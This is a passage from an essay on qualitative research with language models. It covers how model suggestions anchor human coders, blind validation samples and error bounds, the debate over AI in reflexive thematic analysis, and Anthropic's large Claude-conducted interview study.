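In TACT, researchers close the codebook before the final coding. *CentaurTA Studio* (Wang, Huang and Dragut, 2026) describes a system that keeps changing its instructions as researchers correct it. One model proposes codes with quotations, and a second judges them. A third, simulating a human reviewer, drafts feedback, which an expert edits and confirms. The system then turns the confirmed feedback into general principles and adds them to the first two models' prompts for the next batch.

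Wang and colleagues tested different kinds of feedback on personal reflections by Chinese students:

| Feedback | Score | Time |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 81% | 3 minutes |
| Simulated reviewer only | 85% | 7 minutes |
| Expert only | 90% | 42 minutes |
| Simulated draft, then expert | 90% | 25 minutes |

The drafts saved the expert 17 minutes without lowering the score. The system saved even more time by turning corrections into principles. Without this step, the score was slightly higher, at 92%, but the work took three hours, apparently because the expert had to keep correcting the same errors.

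The scores are the share of rules that a language model judged the output to satisfy. Because 7 of the 18 rules for coding were about format or language, a score of 90% doesn't mean that 90% of the codes were good interpretations. The model's judgments agreed fairly well with one expert's (a kappa of 0.68), but less well on the rules specific to the subject. Only three people gave feedback in the study. The expert also starts from a drafted verdict instead of coding before seeing any output.

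A principle can also spread a mistake. Suppose the home-care researcher corrects three passages in which "It's fine" expressed resignation. The system might generate a principle that the phrase always expresses resignation, and miscode every contented worker who uses it in later batches. The researcher can read and edit the principles, so she might catch this. But Wang and colleagues describe applying new principles only to later batches, which would leave early and late interviews coded by different rules. A researcher could avoid this inconsistency by using the corrections to develop the codebook on a sample, then keeping the principles unchanged while recoding all the interviews.

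## Whether human review catches the model's errors

Most of the designs described so far depend on a person noticing when the model is wrong. That person usually sees the model's answer before deciding, so their judgment may be drawn toward it, an effect called anchoring.

### An experiment with suggested codes

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how a model's suggestions influence the codes people choose. Their experiment involved 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations, and they registered their hypotheses in advance. Most of the work used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people read each excerpt and chose from a list of 20 codes. One group worked unaided. The others saw GPT-4's suggested codes in one of three forms: a line of text, the same text with a note that it came from AI, or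 codes already highlighted on the form.

The researchers then calculated what share of GPT-4's codes the reviewers had also applied:

| Reviewers who had to choose the code | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The shift changed the findings. By majority vote of three, unaided reviewers found four excerpts in which someone based a health decision on data. Reviewers who saw the suggestions as text found 19, which moved this motive from the rarest of three to joint second. The shift also raised GPT-4's average F1 from 0.47, measured against the unaided reviewers' codes, to 0.79, measured against the codes of people who had seen its suggestions. A team that measures a model's accuracy against labels people made by reviewing its output is therefore partly comparing the model with itself.

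These results don't show that the reviewers accepted wrong codes. With 20 codes to remember, people working alone probably overlooked some that applied, and a suggestion could have reminded them. The study compared the reviewers with an unaided crowd whose members often disagreed, not with an expert reading. Schroeder and colleagues included questions to check whether people understood the task, and suggestions made no significant difference to the failure rate. But they chose these questions because nearly everyone in an earlier test had agreed on the answers, so the results are weak evidence of how carefully people judged the ambiguous excerpts.

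The suggestions came from a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and, in one group, from Llama 3.1 70B. Today's models would make better suggestions, so accepting them would do less harm on average, but reviewers may not be any better at spotting the remaining errors.

### When the suggestion is wrong

To measure how many errors reviewers catch, researchers need a task with right answers. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. Reviewers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors that they could see only if they understood the rules for counting emissions.

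This resembles the difference between checking a quotation and checking a code. However, the 31% may come from just one or two tables, because each person was scored on seven, four of which had errors. Everyone saw a suggested figure, so the result could reflect anchoring, the difficulty of the rules, or both.

Half of the reviewers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They let more errors through than the others but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy hardly differed. Forms for reviewing codes could easily have the same effect if they require a reason for rejecting a code but not for accepting one. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

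Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, included the comparison that Beck and colleagues lacked. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowdworkers to judge whether messages to students counted as effective praise, which means praise for effort and not for ability. GPT-4's suggestions were right 80% of the time. On the items where GPT-4 was wrong, people made these shares of errors:

| What people saw | Tutors | Crowdworkers |
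|---|---:|---:|
| The message only | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-4's answer | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-4's answer with written reasons | 75% | 80% |

Many of these items were hard even without a suggestion, but a wrong suggestion made people considerably less accurate, and they were more likely to follow it when it came with written reasons. This is another reason for a researcher to judge a passage before reading the model's rationale for a code.

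The tutors followed wrong suggestions less often than the crowdworkers did, but they also overrode correct ones more often. Their accuracy stayed at about 70%, below that of GPT-4 alone. Without help they were no better at the task than the crowdworkers, so the study is weak evidence about reviewers whose expertise gives them an advantage.

### Analysts who know the material

Choi and colleagues (2024) were among the first to test anchoring when analysts make topic lists. Analysts who saw a model's list worked faster but ended up with different lists from those who didn't. *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) repeated the design with six analysts and 23 school improvement plans, and added a condition in which analysts saw the model's list along with a warning about anchoring.

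In the first stage, two analysts in each condition developed a list of topics from 11 plans. The unaided pair produced 15 topics, four of which were also on the model's list of eight. The pair who saw the model's list produced eight topics, three of which were on it. The pair who saw both the list and the warning produced 11, seven of which were on the list. With only two analysts per condition, this is very weak evidence, but there is no sign that the warning helped.

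All six analysts then spent an hour combining their lists into a single list of 13 topics. Five of these, including attendance and classroom environment, were missing from the model's list. The analysts also rejected two of the model's topics, including "education", as too broad. The discussion probably worked as well as it did because two of the analysts had never seen the model's list.

In the second stage, the analysts applied the final list to 12 more plans:

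| | Unaided | Suggestions | Suggestions and warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreement with the model | 55% | 73% | 71% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words read per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The article *Mitigating Anchoring Bias When Using AI in Social Work Research* advises researchers to be aware of anchoring and ask critical questions about the output. This is sensible, but in this test awareness reduced agreement with the model by only two percentage points. Analysts may have worked faster in the last column because of practice, since they all did the condition with the warning last.

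Some researchers correct models extensively. *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026) describes researchers who modified, deleted and rejected a model's codes for material on education in Ghana. They knew the context and repeatedly replaced neutral wording with codes that recognised professional strain. But a record of their changes can't show how many errors they missed. By contrast, Sharma and colleagues report that the 18 researchers who tried DeTAILS made refinements that aligned closely with the model's output, which could mean that the output was good or that it anchored them.

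In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), annotators decided which claims in hateful and other messages were worth fact-checking. The labels were distributed similarly whether or not a model took part, which is mild evidence that anchoring isn't inevitable. However, the two sets of labels weren't independent, because the set made without the model reused one annotator's labels from the set made with it.

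### Agreement after a shared suggestion

Akter and colleagues' analysts agreed more with each other when they saw suggestions, with kappa rising from 0.57 to 0.71. Coders can agree more without reading the data any better, so this rise alone does not show that the coding became more reliable.

Suppose two coders in the home-care study are coding ambiguous remarks such as "It's fine", and each, working alone, applies "resignation" at random half the time. They will agree on about 50% of the remarks. Now suppose both see the same model suggestion for each remark, and each coder accepts it without much thought four times out of five and otherwise decides as before. Each then gives the model's answer 90% of the time, and the two agree on 82% of the remarks (0.9² + 0.1²), even though neither has learned anything new about the workers.

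A suggestion can also raise agreement for a good reason, such as by reminding both coders of a code they would have overlooked. The kappa would look the same in both cases. Beck and colleagues note that studies reporting good results from human review of machine-made labels have often measured quality by agreement between reviewers, which has this problem. Coders who want to report agreement as evidence of reliability need to code independently of the model and of each other.

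Replacing the human reviewer with a second model doesn't solve this, since models often share errors. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) calls the practice circular validation.

### How long review takes

Reviewing suggestions is often no faster than coding from scratch. Schroeder and colleagues found that unaided people took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, while those with GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79. Some of the extra time may have gone to rating how helpful the suggestions were, which only people with suggestions had to do. So the experiment shows no time saving, but it doesn't establish that suggestions slow people down. People with suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task.

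Tutors in Chen and colleagues' study took 6.7 seconds per message without help, 5.9 seconds with a suggested answer, and 10.3 seconds with both a suggested answer and written reasons. Akter and colleagues' analysts read at almost the same speed with and without suggestions, excluding the condition that came last. The clearest time saving is in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025), where experts recording details of events from documents took 25% less time when a model had filled them in first.

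A model can save an expert time by showing her where a date or place appears in a text, because she can confirm it at a glance. To check whether "It's fine" expresses resignation, a researcher has to read the passage and its context just as she would without the model, and then read the model's suggestion too. If reviewing interpretive codes is much faster than making them, researchers should check whether the reviewers are still reading the passages.

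### Ways to reduce anchoring

The most direct way to reduce reviewers' over-reliance on the model is to have them code the data before they see its answer. In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), people extracted every comparison between methods from published papers, GPT-4 then checked their entries, and a person settled any disagreements. Earlier experiments outside qualitative research found that making people commit to an answer before they see an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance.

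If the collection is large, coding first is practical only for a sample. Some researchers also dislike it. In *Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant*, Puranik, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 qualitative researchers. Many were uncomfortable with having AI check their codes because it undermined their sense of owning the analysis. They were more open to suggestions they could accept or reject, but that arrangement is the most likely to anchor their judgment.

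A model can also help reviewers without showing them its answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested ten ways to help people check facts in AI-written sentences. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and selected quotations helped where the AI was right, without misleading them where it was wrong.

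The system decided the sentences the AI was confident about and passed the rest to people. When people were shown evidence, the combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when people had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone. But as people gained practice, showing them evidence stopped helping, and showing them verdicts became harmful.

In the home-care study, the model could mark every passage where a worker talks about getting used to something, without naming a code. This would still influence the researcher, because the model chooses which passages she sees, but she would have to decide what they mean. None of these studies tested this kind of marking on interviews.

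Schroeder and colleagues suggest that people might converge less on the model's answer if they also saw alternatives. For the remark "It's fine", the model could present the best case for resignation and the best case for contentment. They didn't test this, but Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance on AI but also made people reject more good advice. This trade-off may be acceptable in interpretive work, since a researcher who rejects a reasonable reading has at least considered it.

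**Blind samples.** Researchers can accept some anchoring in the main review and measure the model's errors separately on samples that people code without seeing its output, as TACT does. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), two raters applied a yes-or-no code to 200 survey responses without seeing the model's labels, using a codebook fixed before they started. The model's labels still agreed more closely with those of the rater who had adapted the codebook into the model's prompt (a kappa of 0.91) than with the other rater's (0.80), so the person who writes the prompt is not the ideal person to test it.

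Only 100 of the responses were randomly selected, and on those the kappas were lower, at 0.71 and 0.66, probably in part because the code was much rarer among them. But a random subset resembles the full dataset, so these are the results that apply to it.

### What checking a random sample can establish

Suppose the home-care researcher codes 50 random passages blind and the model's codes match hers every time. It would be easy to conclude that the model makes practically no errors. But if the model were wrong on 6% of all passages, there would still be a 4.5% chance of drawing 50 passages without an error (0.94⁵⁰). The usual way to express this is that, with 95% confidence, the error rate is below about 6%. A good approximation is to divide 3 by the number of items checked:

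| Items checked, with no errors | The error rate could still be as high as |
|---:|---:|
| 24 | 12% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The first row is a real case from *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), in which two experts reviewed 24 random items that a model had judged in clinical trial documents and confirmed all of them. They also confirmed 35 of the 40 items on which the model was least confident. The paper concludes that the method is about as accurate as having two people work independently, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion. The experts also seem to have been confirming the model's decisions instead of making their own, in which case anchoring could have hidden some errors.

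The sample has to include passages the model left uncoded, and rare codes need larger samples. If a code applies to 2% of passages, a random sample of 50 will contain only about one example. *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (2023) recommends having at least two experts code between 250 and 1,250 random texts, and considerably more for codes that apply to fewer than 1% of texts. If the researchers improve the codebook after seeing the errors, they should test it again on texts they haven't used yet.

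The human codes in the sample can be wrong too. Agreement among the human coders in the study by Nakamura and colleagues sometimes fell below the usual standards for content analysis, though a trained team would probably have done better. In *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025), the model and the human coders disagreed somewhat more on the last 200 documents, perhaps because the coders were tired. A person who codes the sample documents in random order, over several short sessions, is less likely to mistake errors caused by her own fatigue for errors by the model.

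### Using a sample to correct a count

A hand-coded sample can do more than estimate the error rate. Suppose a model codes 2,000 passages and finds a theme in 30% of them. The researcher draws a random sample and codes it without seeing the model's answers. In that sample the model finds the theme in 31% of passages, but she finds it in 24%. The model therefore overcounts by about seven percentage points, which she can subtract from its total:

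corrected share = 30% − (31% − 24%) = 23%

She corrects her own 24% because the model's results show that the sample happened to contain slightly more of the theme than the whole collection does. If the sample had 200 passages and she and the model disagreed on 26 of them, the corrected estimate would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, compared with about six from her sample alone. This modest improvement would be larger if she and the model agreed more often.

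*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) develops a general form of this correction called design-based supervised learning, which also works for relationships between codes and other variables. *Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos et al., *Science*, 2023) presents a closely related method. Neither method requires the model to be accurate, but they mainly require the researcher to choose the sample at random and know each text's chance of selection, which must be above zero. If she picks interesting passages instead, the correction can make the estimate worse.

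Documents don't all need the same chance of being selected for review. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) applied the method to 4,879 documents from an evaluation of software that redacts names, race and similar details. A reviewer read 103 of them, 78 short and 25 long. Long documents were less likely to be selected, so each one read counted for about 140 documents and each short one for about 26. This weighting let the reviewer save time by reading mostly short documents without biasing the result.

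This kind of correction can also remove errors that differ between groups of respondents, if the sample includes enough people from each group. It can't remove the coder's own bias, because it treats her codes as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses the more realistic case where the human codes also contain errors.

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao found that language models made uneven errors when coding interviews with Rohingya refugees. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023), they propose a different approach. Experts code a subset of the interviews, and the researchers train a small model on those codes to predict the codes for the rest. The model learns to reproduce the experts' interpretations, but this takes a lot of hand coding, with 200 interviews used for the test set alone.

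These methods suit counts because a count has a fixed definition and a yes-or-no answer for every passage. Developing themes involves neither. There is no complete list of possible themes for a researcher to sample, and no share of themes that a model has overcounted. The correction can show that 23% of passages express resignation rather than 30%, but not whether resignation is the right idea for understanding these workers, or which of the model's 600 coded passages are wrong.

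### Whether researchers lose touch with their data

Long before language models, qualitative researchers worried that the spread of software for storing and retrieving coded passages would distance them from their data. The concern is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for or against it.

The 16 researchers in Puranik and colleagues' study generally preferred to code without AI and did not want to give up interpretive authority. These interviews are good evidence of what researchers value, but they don't measure what they forgot or failed to learn about their material.

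In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers who saw suggestions said they understood the community's concerns better and could explain them better. But they were rating their own understanding after reading about 20 excerpts each, and the experiment didn't test what they knew about the community. The suggestions may have taught them something, or a plausible list of codes may have made the excerpts seem easier to understand than they were.

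A direct test wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could analyse the same interviews either by hand or by reviewing a model's codes, then answer questions about them from memory. In the home-care study, they might be asked which workers like doing their notes in the car, or who said the tablets were fine and then complained about them ten minutes later. Their answers would also help to show whether familiarity with the interviews makes people better at catching errors. This seems likely, because many mistakes in interpretation are visible only to someone who remembers the rest of the interview.

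Without such a test, a team has to decide how much to read as a precaution. Coding a blind sample helps a little, but a sample that is good for measuring errors isn't ideal for getting to know people. With fifty random passages from 300 interviews, the researcher would read a little from each of nearly fifty workers. Reading ten whole interviews would teach her much more about ten workers, but would give a less reliable estimate of the model's error rate, because passages from the same person tend to be similar.

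## Whether some interpretation should never be delegated

Reading whole interviews helps a researcher catch a model's mistakes, but many qualitative researchers would want her to read them even if the model made none. In December 2025, Jowsey and colleagues published an open letter in *Qualitative Inquiry* in which 419 experienced researchers from 32 countries reject generative AI for reflexive qualitative research. Its five lead signatories include Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed reflexive thematic analysis.

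### The open letter

The signatories give three reasons. Models can't make meaning, because they predict words statistically and don't understand them. Reflexive analysis is a human practice that requires "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher" (Jowsey and colleagues). AI also harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content for AI companies.

The signatories acknowledge that the harms are an ethical objection, not a methodological one, but they "see them as interconnected". Presumably, they mean that even a small harm is hard to justify if a model has nothing legitimate to add to an analysis. Glessmer (2026) quotes their passage in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)* and welcomes the letter.

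*Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026) is a reply to researchers who, according to Goh, call AI "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis". Goh heads a company that sells an AI platform for qualitative research. The researchers' position rules out using AI for a first pass of codes as well as for finished themes, whatever the safeguards. But it applies only to reflexive approaches, so it doesn't cover a team that has a model apply a fixed codebook to 10,000 survey comments.

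The boundary is less clear in practice. Braun and Clarke complained in 2023 that researchers mix reflexive thematic analysis with codebooks and tests of agreement, which assume that a passage has a correct code. A team that does this may call its work reflexive, so the letter may seem to apply even though the team is using a quite different method.

### Bad interpretation or the wrong interpreter

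The letter makes two separate arguments. The first is that models interpret badly, so researchers who rely on them will get poor findings. Better models could answer that objection. The second is that the researcher's own interpreting is part of the study, so handing it over changes the study however good the model is.

Suppose the home-care researcher was once a care worker herself, and hears resignation in "It's fine. You get used to it" because she used to say the same to her own manager. In reflexive analysis, that history is a resource. She would examine it, including where it might mislead her, and tell readers about it. If a model correctly suggests resignation before she does, she can explain why she agreed, but she can no longer say how the interpretation came about.

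Glessmer, in *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)*, explains that Braun and Clarke also distinguish two kinds of theme. "Good experiences of healthcare" is a topic, which a researcher could write down before reading any data. "Validation of my personhood" is an interpretation that unites quite different experiences, and she can develop it only through the analysis. On Braun and Clarke's view, she constructs such a theme rather than discovering it, so there is no correct list of themes to score a model against.

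The claim that models can't make meaning could belong to either argument. If it is a prediction of poor results, evidence can count against it, such as ChatGPT-5 matching the better of two human analysts at finding themes in a focus group. If it is about what happens inside the model, no result could count against it, but it also doesn't show that researchers should avoid the output. Researchers use search indexes every day, even though the indexes understand nothing. To reach the letter's conclusion, the signatories also need the premise that whoever interprets the material must understand it, which is the argument from method.

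*Engaged and Responsible Scholarship* (2025), published a month earlier in *Business & Society*, similarly argues that placing a model between researchers and the people they study distorts the conditions for sound knowledge.

### What high agreement can answer

Goh replies with evidence of AI's performance. In a study of 371 transcripts of children's classroom discussions, AI reached 96% agreement with expert analysts on the children's reasoning. In a review of 298 reports for United Nations agencies, agreement was 92%. These results bear on the argument from capability, though Goh has a commercial interest in the answer. They don't answer the argument from method, because reflexive researchers reject agreement with experts as a measure of their own work.

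Goh's account of the disagreements is more useful. In the classroom study, the AI counted a child's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument. The human analysts had dismissed the anecdote, and the disagreement made them reconsider what counts as reasoning. Goh concludes that AI can prompt analysts to be reflexive even though it isn't reflexive itself. This is plausible, but the example depends on the analysts having already formed their own reading. If they had started from the AI's codes, they might never have noticed their assumption about anecdotes.

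Goh also says that the signatories are defending an identity built on slow manual work. Even if he is right about their motives, their argument could still be sound. He makes a better point about the consequences of refusal. Analysing the classroom study by hand would have taken two research assistants most of an academic year, and many teams can't afford that. If they analyse less material as a result, their findings will draw on fewer people's accounts.

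### The problem of opacity

Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin object to AI for different reasons in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, a November 2025 position paper. They accept that nobody can reproduce an interpretive study exactly, so they ask whether others can follow how the researcher worked (dependability) and trace the findings back to the data (confirmability).

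Teixeira and colleagues argue that generative AI currently fails both tests. Companies don't disclose what they trained their models on, the models change quickly, and most studies leave out details such as the prompts and the model version. Checking the output also takes time, particularly because a researcher has to look for what the model missed as well as for its mistakes. They doubt that using the model saves any time once this checking is included.

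Much of this is a criticism of current practice, and blind samples and evidence trails like TACT's largely address it. But neither reveals missing themes. Somebody has to develop themes independently to find those, so verification takes the most work where the interpretation is deepest.

Teixeira and colleagues also warn that if many researchers take their first codes from the same few models, codebooks across a field could become more alike. No check within a single study would reveal this, and each team might find its own suggestions reasonable.

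### Replies to the letter

*Qualitative Inquiry* published at least four replies in the first half of 2026. The earliest, *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, came out in February and opposes a categorical ban.

In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) compare AI to the software that qualitative researchers already use to manage coded data. They think AI can legitimately support reflexive work if researchers keep close control of it, and that refusing it altogether would isolate qualitative research from changes elsewhere. The comparison fits some uses better than others, because older software mostly returns passages that the researcher has coded herself, while a language model can also interpret them.

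In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, Greenhalgh (2026) shares the signatories' concerns about meaning-making, reflexivity, bias and the environment, but denies that these justify rejecting every use of generative AI. She would ask who holds epistemic authority, roughly meaning whose judgment decides what counts as knowledge, and separate AI-led analysis from human-led practice.

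This is a better dividing line than whether a researcher used a model at all, but it can be hard to apply. A reviewer with the power to overrule every code may overrule hardly any, especially if anchoring draws her toward the model's answers. Readers can tell who led an analysis only if they know what the researcher changed and what she thought before she saw the output.

Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?* (2026), point out that generative AI systems differ. A researcher can run many models on her own computer, and some developers publish their models' training data. The complaint about opacity therefore applies more to commercial chatbots than to language models in general.

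They also think a model can be useful whether or not it understands anything, because it represents each word according to its context. They suggest having it offer alternative readings, find cases that contradict an interpretation, and help test where the interpretation stops applying. They say researchers should practise "technological reflexivity", which means examining how the tool shapes the analysis. This includes recording prompts, looking for bias, and analysing part of the data independently for comparison.

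Open models can keep transcripts private and let other teams use exactly the same version. But the models that fit on an ordinary computer are usually weaker, as Mistral-7B's poor results showed. Published training data also does little to explain a particular answer. Even with access to trillions of words of it, the home-care researcher wouldn't know why the model took "It's fine" as contentment.

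### Analysis without coding

In a paper that Glessmer summarises in detail, Nguyen-Trung and Friese (2026) propose a larger change. They would have researchers question a model about the material instead of making it imitate human coding, because they think this imitation is partly why researchers get poor results. People code because they can't keep forty interviews in mind at once, and a model doesn't have this limitation in the same way.

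In this dialogue, the model retrieves passages, summarises them and points out contrasts. The researcher works out how and why things happen and what they mean, and a pattern becomes a theme only when she decides it matters. She keeps checking whether the model's answers fit the data and whether it has missed contrary cases. Nguyen-Trung and Friese argue that this is compatible with reflexivity because researchers have always thought with the help of books, diagrams and colleagues.

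They also criticise many tests of AI in qualitative research. A prompt that asks for "between four and eight themes", for instance, gives the model no basis for choosing which ones to keep if it finds more. Some of their technical objections are dated, such as the claim that a model can't store ideas for later steps. Current agents can write notes to a file and return to them.

More seriously, their proposal might not address their own warning that researchers who don't code by hand may not know their data well enough to judge a conclusion. They would replace line-by-line coding with conversation, which they expect to keep researchers immersed in the material. It might, if the researcher often goes back to the transcripts, but she could also have a long and interesting conversation about interviews she has barely read.

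Glessmer, who has repeatedly argued against using AI for qualitative analysis, likes the idea of asking a model to find a half-remembered quotation. She is much more wary of summaries, because a plausible one is easy to accept under time pressure.

### Whether supervision in stages is enough

Staged supervision mainly addresses the argument from capability. Whether it also answers the argument from method depends on who interprets first.

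In the usual design, the model proposes codes and the researcher revises and approves them. She is accountable for the result and can reject any of them, but she spends her time judging the model's interpretations rather than forming her own. Researchers who tried DeTAILS had much the same experience. More checkpoints wouldn't help, because they would only give her more output to check.

The home-care researcher could instead read the interviews, code them and draft her themes before asking a model for passages that contradict them, or for the strongest argument that the worker is simply content. She can then still explain where her interpretation came from, and she uses the model more as she would a critical colleague.

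The signatories would presumably reject this design too, since they rule out AI in every phase. But the method seems to lose nothing if a model finds a contradiction and the researcher then rereads the interview and changes her mind. The model has influenced what she rereads, but a colleague's comment would do the same. The argument from method is convincing when a model supplies the interpretation, but much less so when it challenges one.

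However, this design saves little time. Much of the time that models save comes from people reading less, and reading is a large part of reflexive analysis. A team therefore probably can't save much time and still do a reflexive analysis.

There is a good case for never delegating interpretation in a reflexive study, but many qualitative studies don't need to be reflexive. A researcher's own history in home care matters a great deal if she wants to understand what it is like to stop complaining, but hardly matters if she is finding out for an employer how many workers write their notes in the car.

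One reason it matters who did the interpreting, even when the evidence supports the result, is that readers can't verify a theme as they would a count, so an account of how the researcher arrived at it is part of their evidence. This is a good reason to disclose the model's role. A well-supported theme could still be true and useful if a model suggested it, but the team shouldn't present it as the product of reflexive thematic analysis.

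### Harms outside the study

Even Goh takes the ethical objection seriously. He mentions the energy that data centres use and the low pay and brutal conditions of people who train and moderate AI systems in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. Greenhalgh would respond with better governance rather than a general refusal.

One interview study probably uses little extra electricity, since electricity is only part of the already low cost of running the model. But a researcher can reasonably not want to support the way companies make AI. People boycott products for the same reason, though they rarely think their own purchase does much damage.

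Taken alone, however, this objection would apply equally to using a model to sort survey comments or draft an email. It supports a special rule for reflexive studies only if AI has less to offer them, and the case for that depends on the letter's other two grounds.

Delegation also raises a problem of consent. *The ethics of using generative AI for qualitative data analysis*, an editorial by eleven editors of the *Information Systems Journal*, began with an offer from the makers of ATLAS.ti, a program for qualitative analysis, to analyse researchers' data free of charge if the company could use it to train its AI tool. The people interviewed for the research might never have agreed to that use.

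Other journals are also discussing how to handle AI. In October 2026, *Organization Science* published an editorial titled *Qualitative Research in the Age of AI* (Murray, 2026). The exchange in *Qualitative Inquiry* is a debate among researchers, so neither the letter nor the replies establish what the journal will accept. A team should check its target journal's current rules before giving a model any transcripts, because disclosure in the finished paper can't make up for missing consent.

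### Nearly 81,000 interviews conducted by Claude

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic began the largest delegated qualitative study so far, inviting users of its chatbot Claude to discuss their hopes and fears about AI with a version of Claude set up as an interviewer. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on 80,508 interviews in 70 languages and describes the study as probably "the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever conducted".

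Anthropic divided the work roughly as follows. The planning row describes its general procedure, from Anthropic's page about the interviewing tool.

| Step | Claude and other software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Drafts the interview guide | Set the goals, then revise and approve the guide |
| Interviewing | Asks the set questions and chooses the follow-ups | – |
| Creating categories | Groups similar answers | Design the analysis |
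| Classifying | Assigns the categories and rates attitudes to AI | Validate the classifiers by hand |
| Choosing quotations | Picks out representative ones | Check them for identifying details |
| Reporting | – | Interpret the results and write the report |

People were involved in every step except the interviews, which require a lot of interpretation. To choose a follow-up question, an interviewer has to decide what was important in the last answer. Many people began by talking about productivity, then mentioned family or free time when Claude asked what greater productivity would allow them to do. Anthropic concludes that these people really wanted a better life outside work. They may well have, but almost anyone who keeps being asked what efficiency is for will end up naming something more basic, so the question helped to produce the finding. A human interviewer's question could have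 had the same effect, and a reflexive researcher would be expected to discuss it.

The definitions of the categories mattered too. In one part of the report, 27% of people are concerned that AI is unreliable, while in another, 37% raise this as a harm. The first figure comes from answers to a question about concerns, and the second includes everyone who discussed the problem substantively anywhere in the interview. Both may be accurate, but someone had to decide which one answers the research question.

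Nobody could have read all this material in the time available. At five minutes per interview, it would take one person about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. The newsletter writer Benn reports in *Compacting* that, according to Anthropic's appendix, Claude interviewed 112,846 people and the study left out about 32,000 of the interviews as spam, unserious or extremely short. Excluding so many is a consequential decision, since people who give very short answers may differ from those who like talking to a chatbot.

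### What the critics said

Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, argue that Anthropic collected qualitative data but didn't conduct qualitative inquiry. They say Claude has no life history to help it understand participants or make them comfortable, and can't reflect on how it affects what people say. They also object that it follows fixed instructions. This objection is weaker, because Claude adapted its follow-up questions to the answers, and human interviewers often work from a guide too.

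Not having a human interviewer changed what people said, but not always for the worse. According to the appendix that Benn quotes, people talked about grief, money troubles and failed relationships more openly than Anthropic's researchers were used to hearing. Anthropic suggests that people risk little socially by being vulnerable with a machine.

The interviewer was Claude, asking Claude's own users about AI for the company that sells it. In that respect it had an obvious position in relation to the research, although Cotter and colleagues say it had none. One South Korean user, describing how they had lost a friend, told Claude, "I talked more with you". A researcher who interviewed customers about her own company's product would have to consider how her position affected their answers. Anthropic does caution that its sample consisted of active users who already found Claude valuable, and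 that the interview asked about hopes before concerns.

Benn compares the study with the World Bank's *Voices of the Poor*, for which nearly 400 people worked for about two years in the late 1990s to hear from 60,000 people in 23 countries. A note-taker in Bosnia cried during one discussion. The team in Uzbekistan wrote that the most important finding was the "insight and sympathy" they had gained for their own people. This is a particularly clear example of the argument from method, and it long predates language models. If Claude conducts the interviews, no researcher gains that insight and sympathy from conducting them.

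But most readers of the World Bank study never met the participants either. Human researchers also leave out nearly everything they hear. The World Bank teams produced close to 10,000 pages of notes and reports, about one page for every six people, and then a 336-page book. Unlike a language model, though, these researchers had met the participants and could draw on that experience when they decided what to leave out.

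The value of the AI interviews also depends on what they replaced. Anthropic was never going to pay people to conduct 80,508 interviews, so the realistic alternatives were a questionnaire with a few open questions or a much smaller set of human interviews. An AI interviewer is a real improvement on a questionnaire because it can ask "why?" in 70 languages. It also offers more breadth than fifty long conversations led by an experienced researcher, but probably a good deal less understanding.

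Anthropic has since used the interviews much like survey data, finding that for every 10-point increase in an occupation's measured exposure to AI, the share of people who saw a threat to their jobs rose by 1.3 percentage points. The argument from method is weak against that kind of result, but stronger against the claim that the study captures what living with AI is like.

Researchers could test how much a closer human reading would add. Anthropic (2025) published the transcripts of an earlier pilot, in which Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals for about 10 to 15 minutes each. A team could analyse fifty of these transcripts reflexively, without first seeing Anthropic's findings, then interview another fifty people from similar professions in person and analyse those interviews the same way. Comparing both analyses with Anthropic's would help to separate what was lost when Claude interviewed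 people from what was lost when it read the transcripts.
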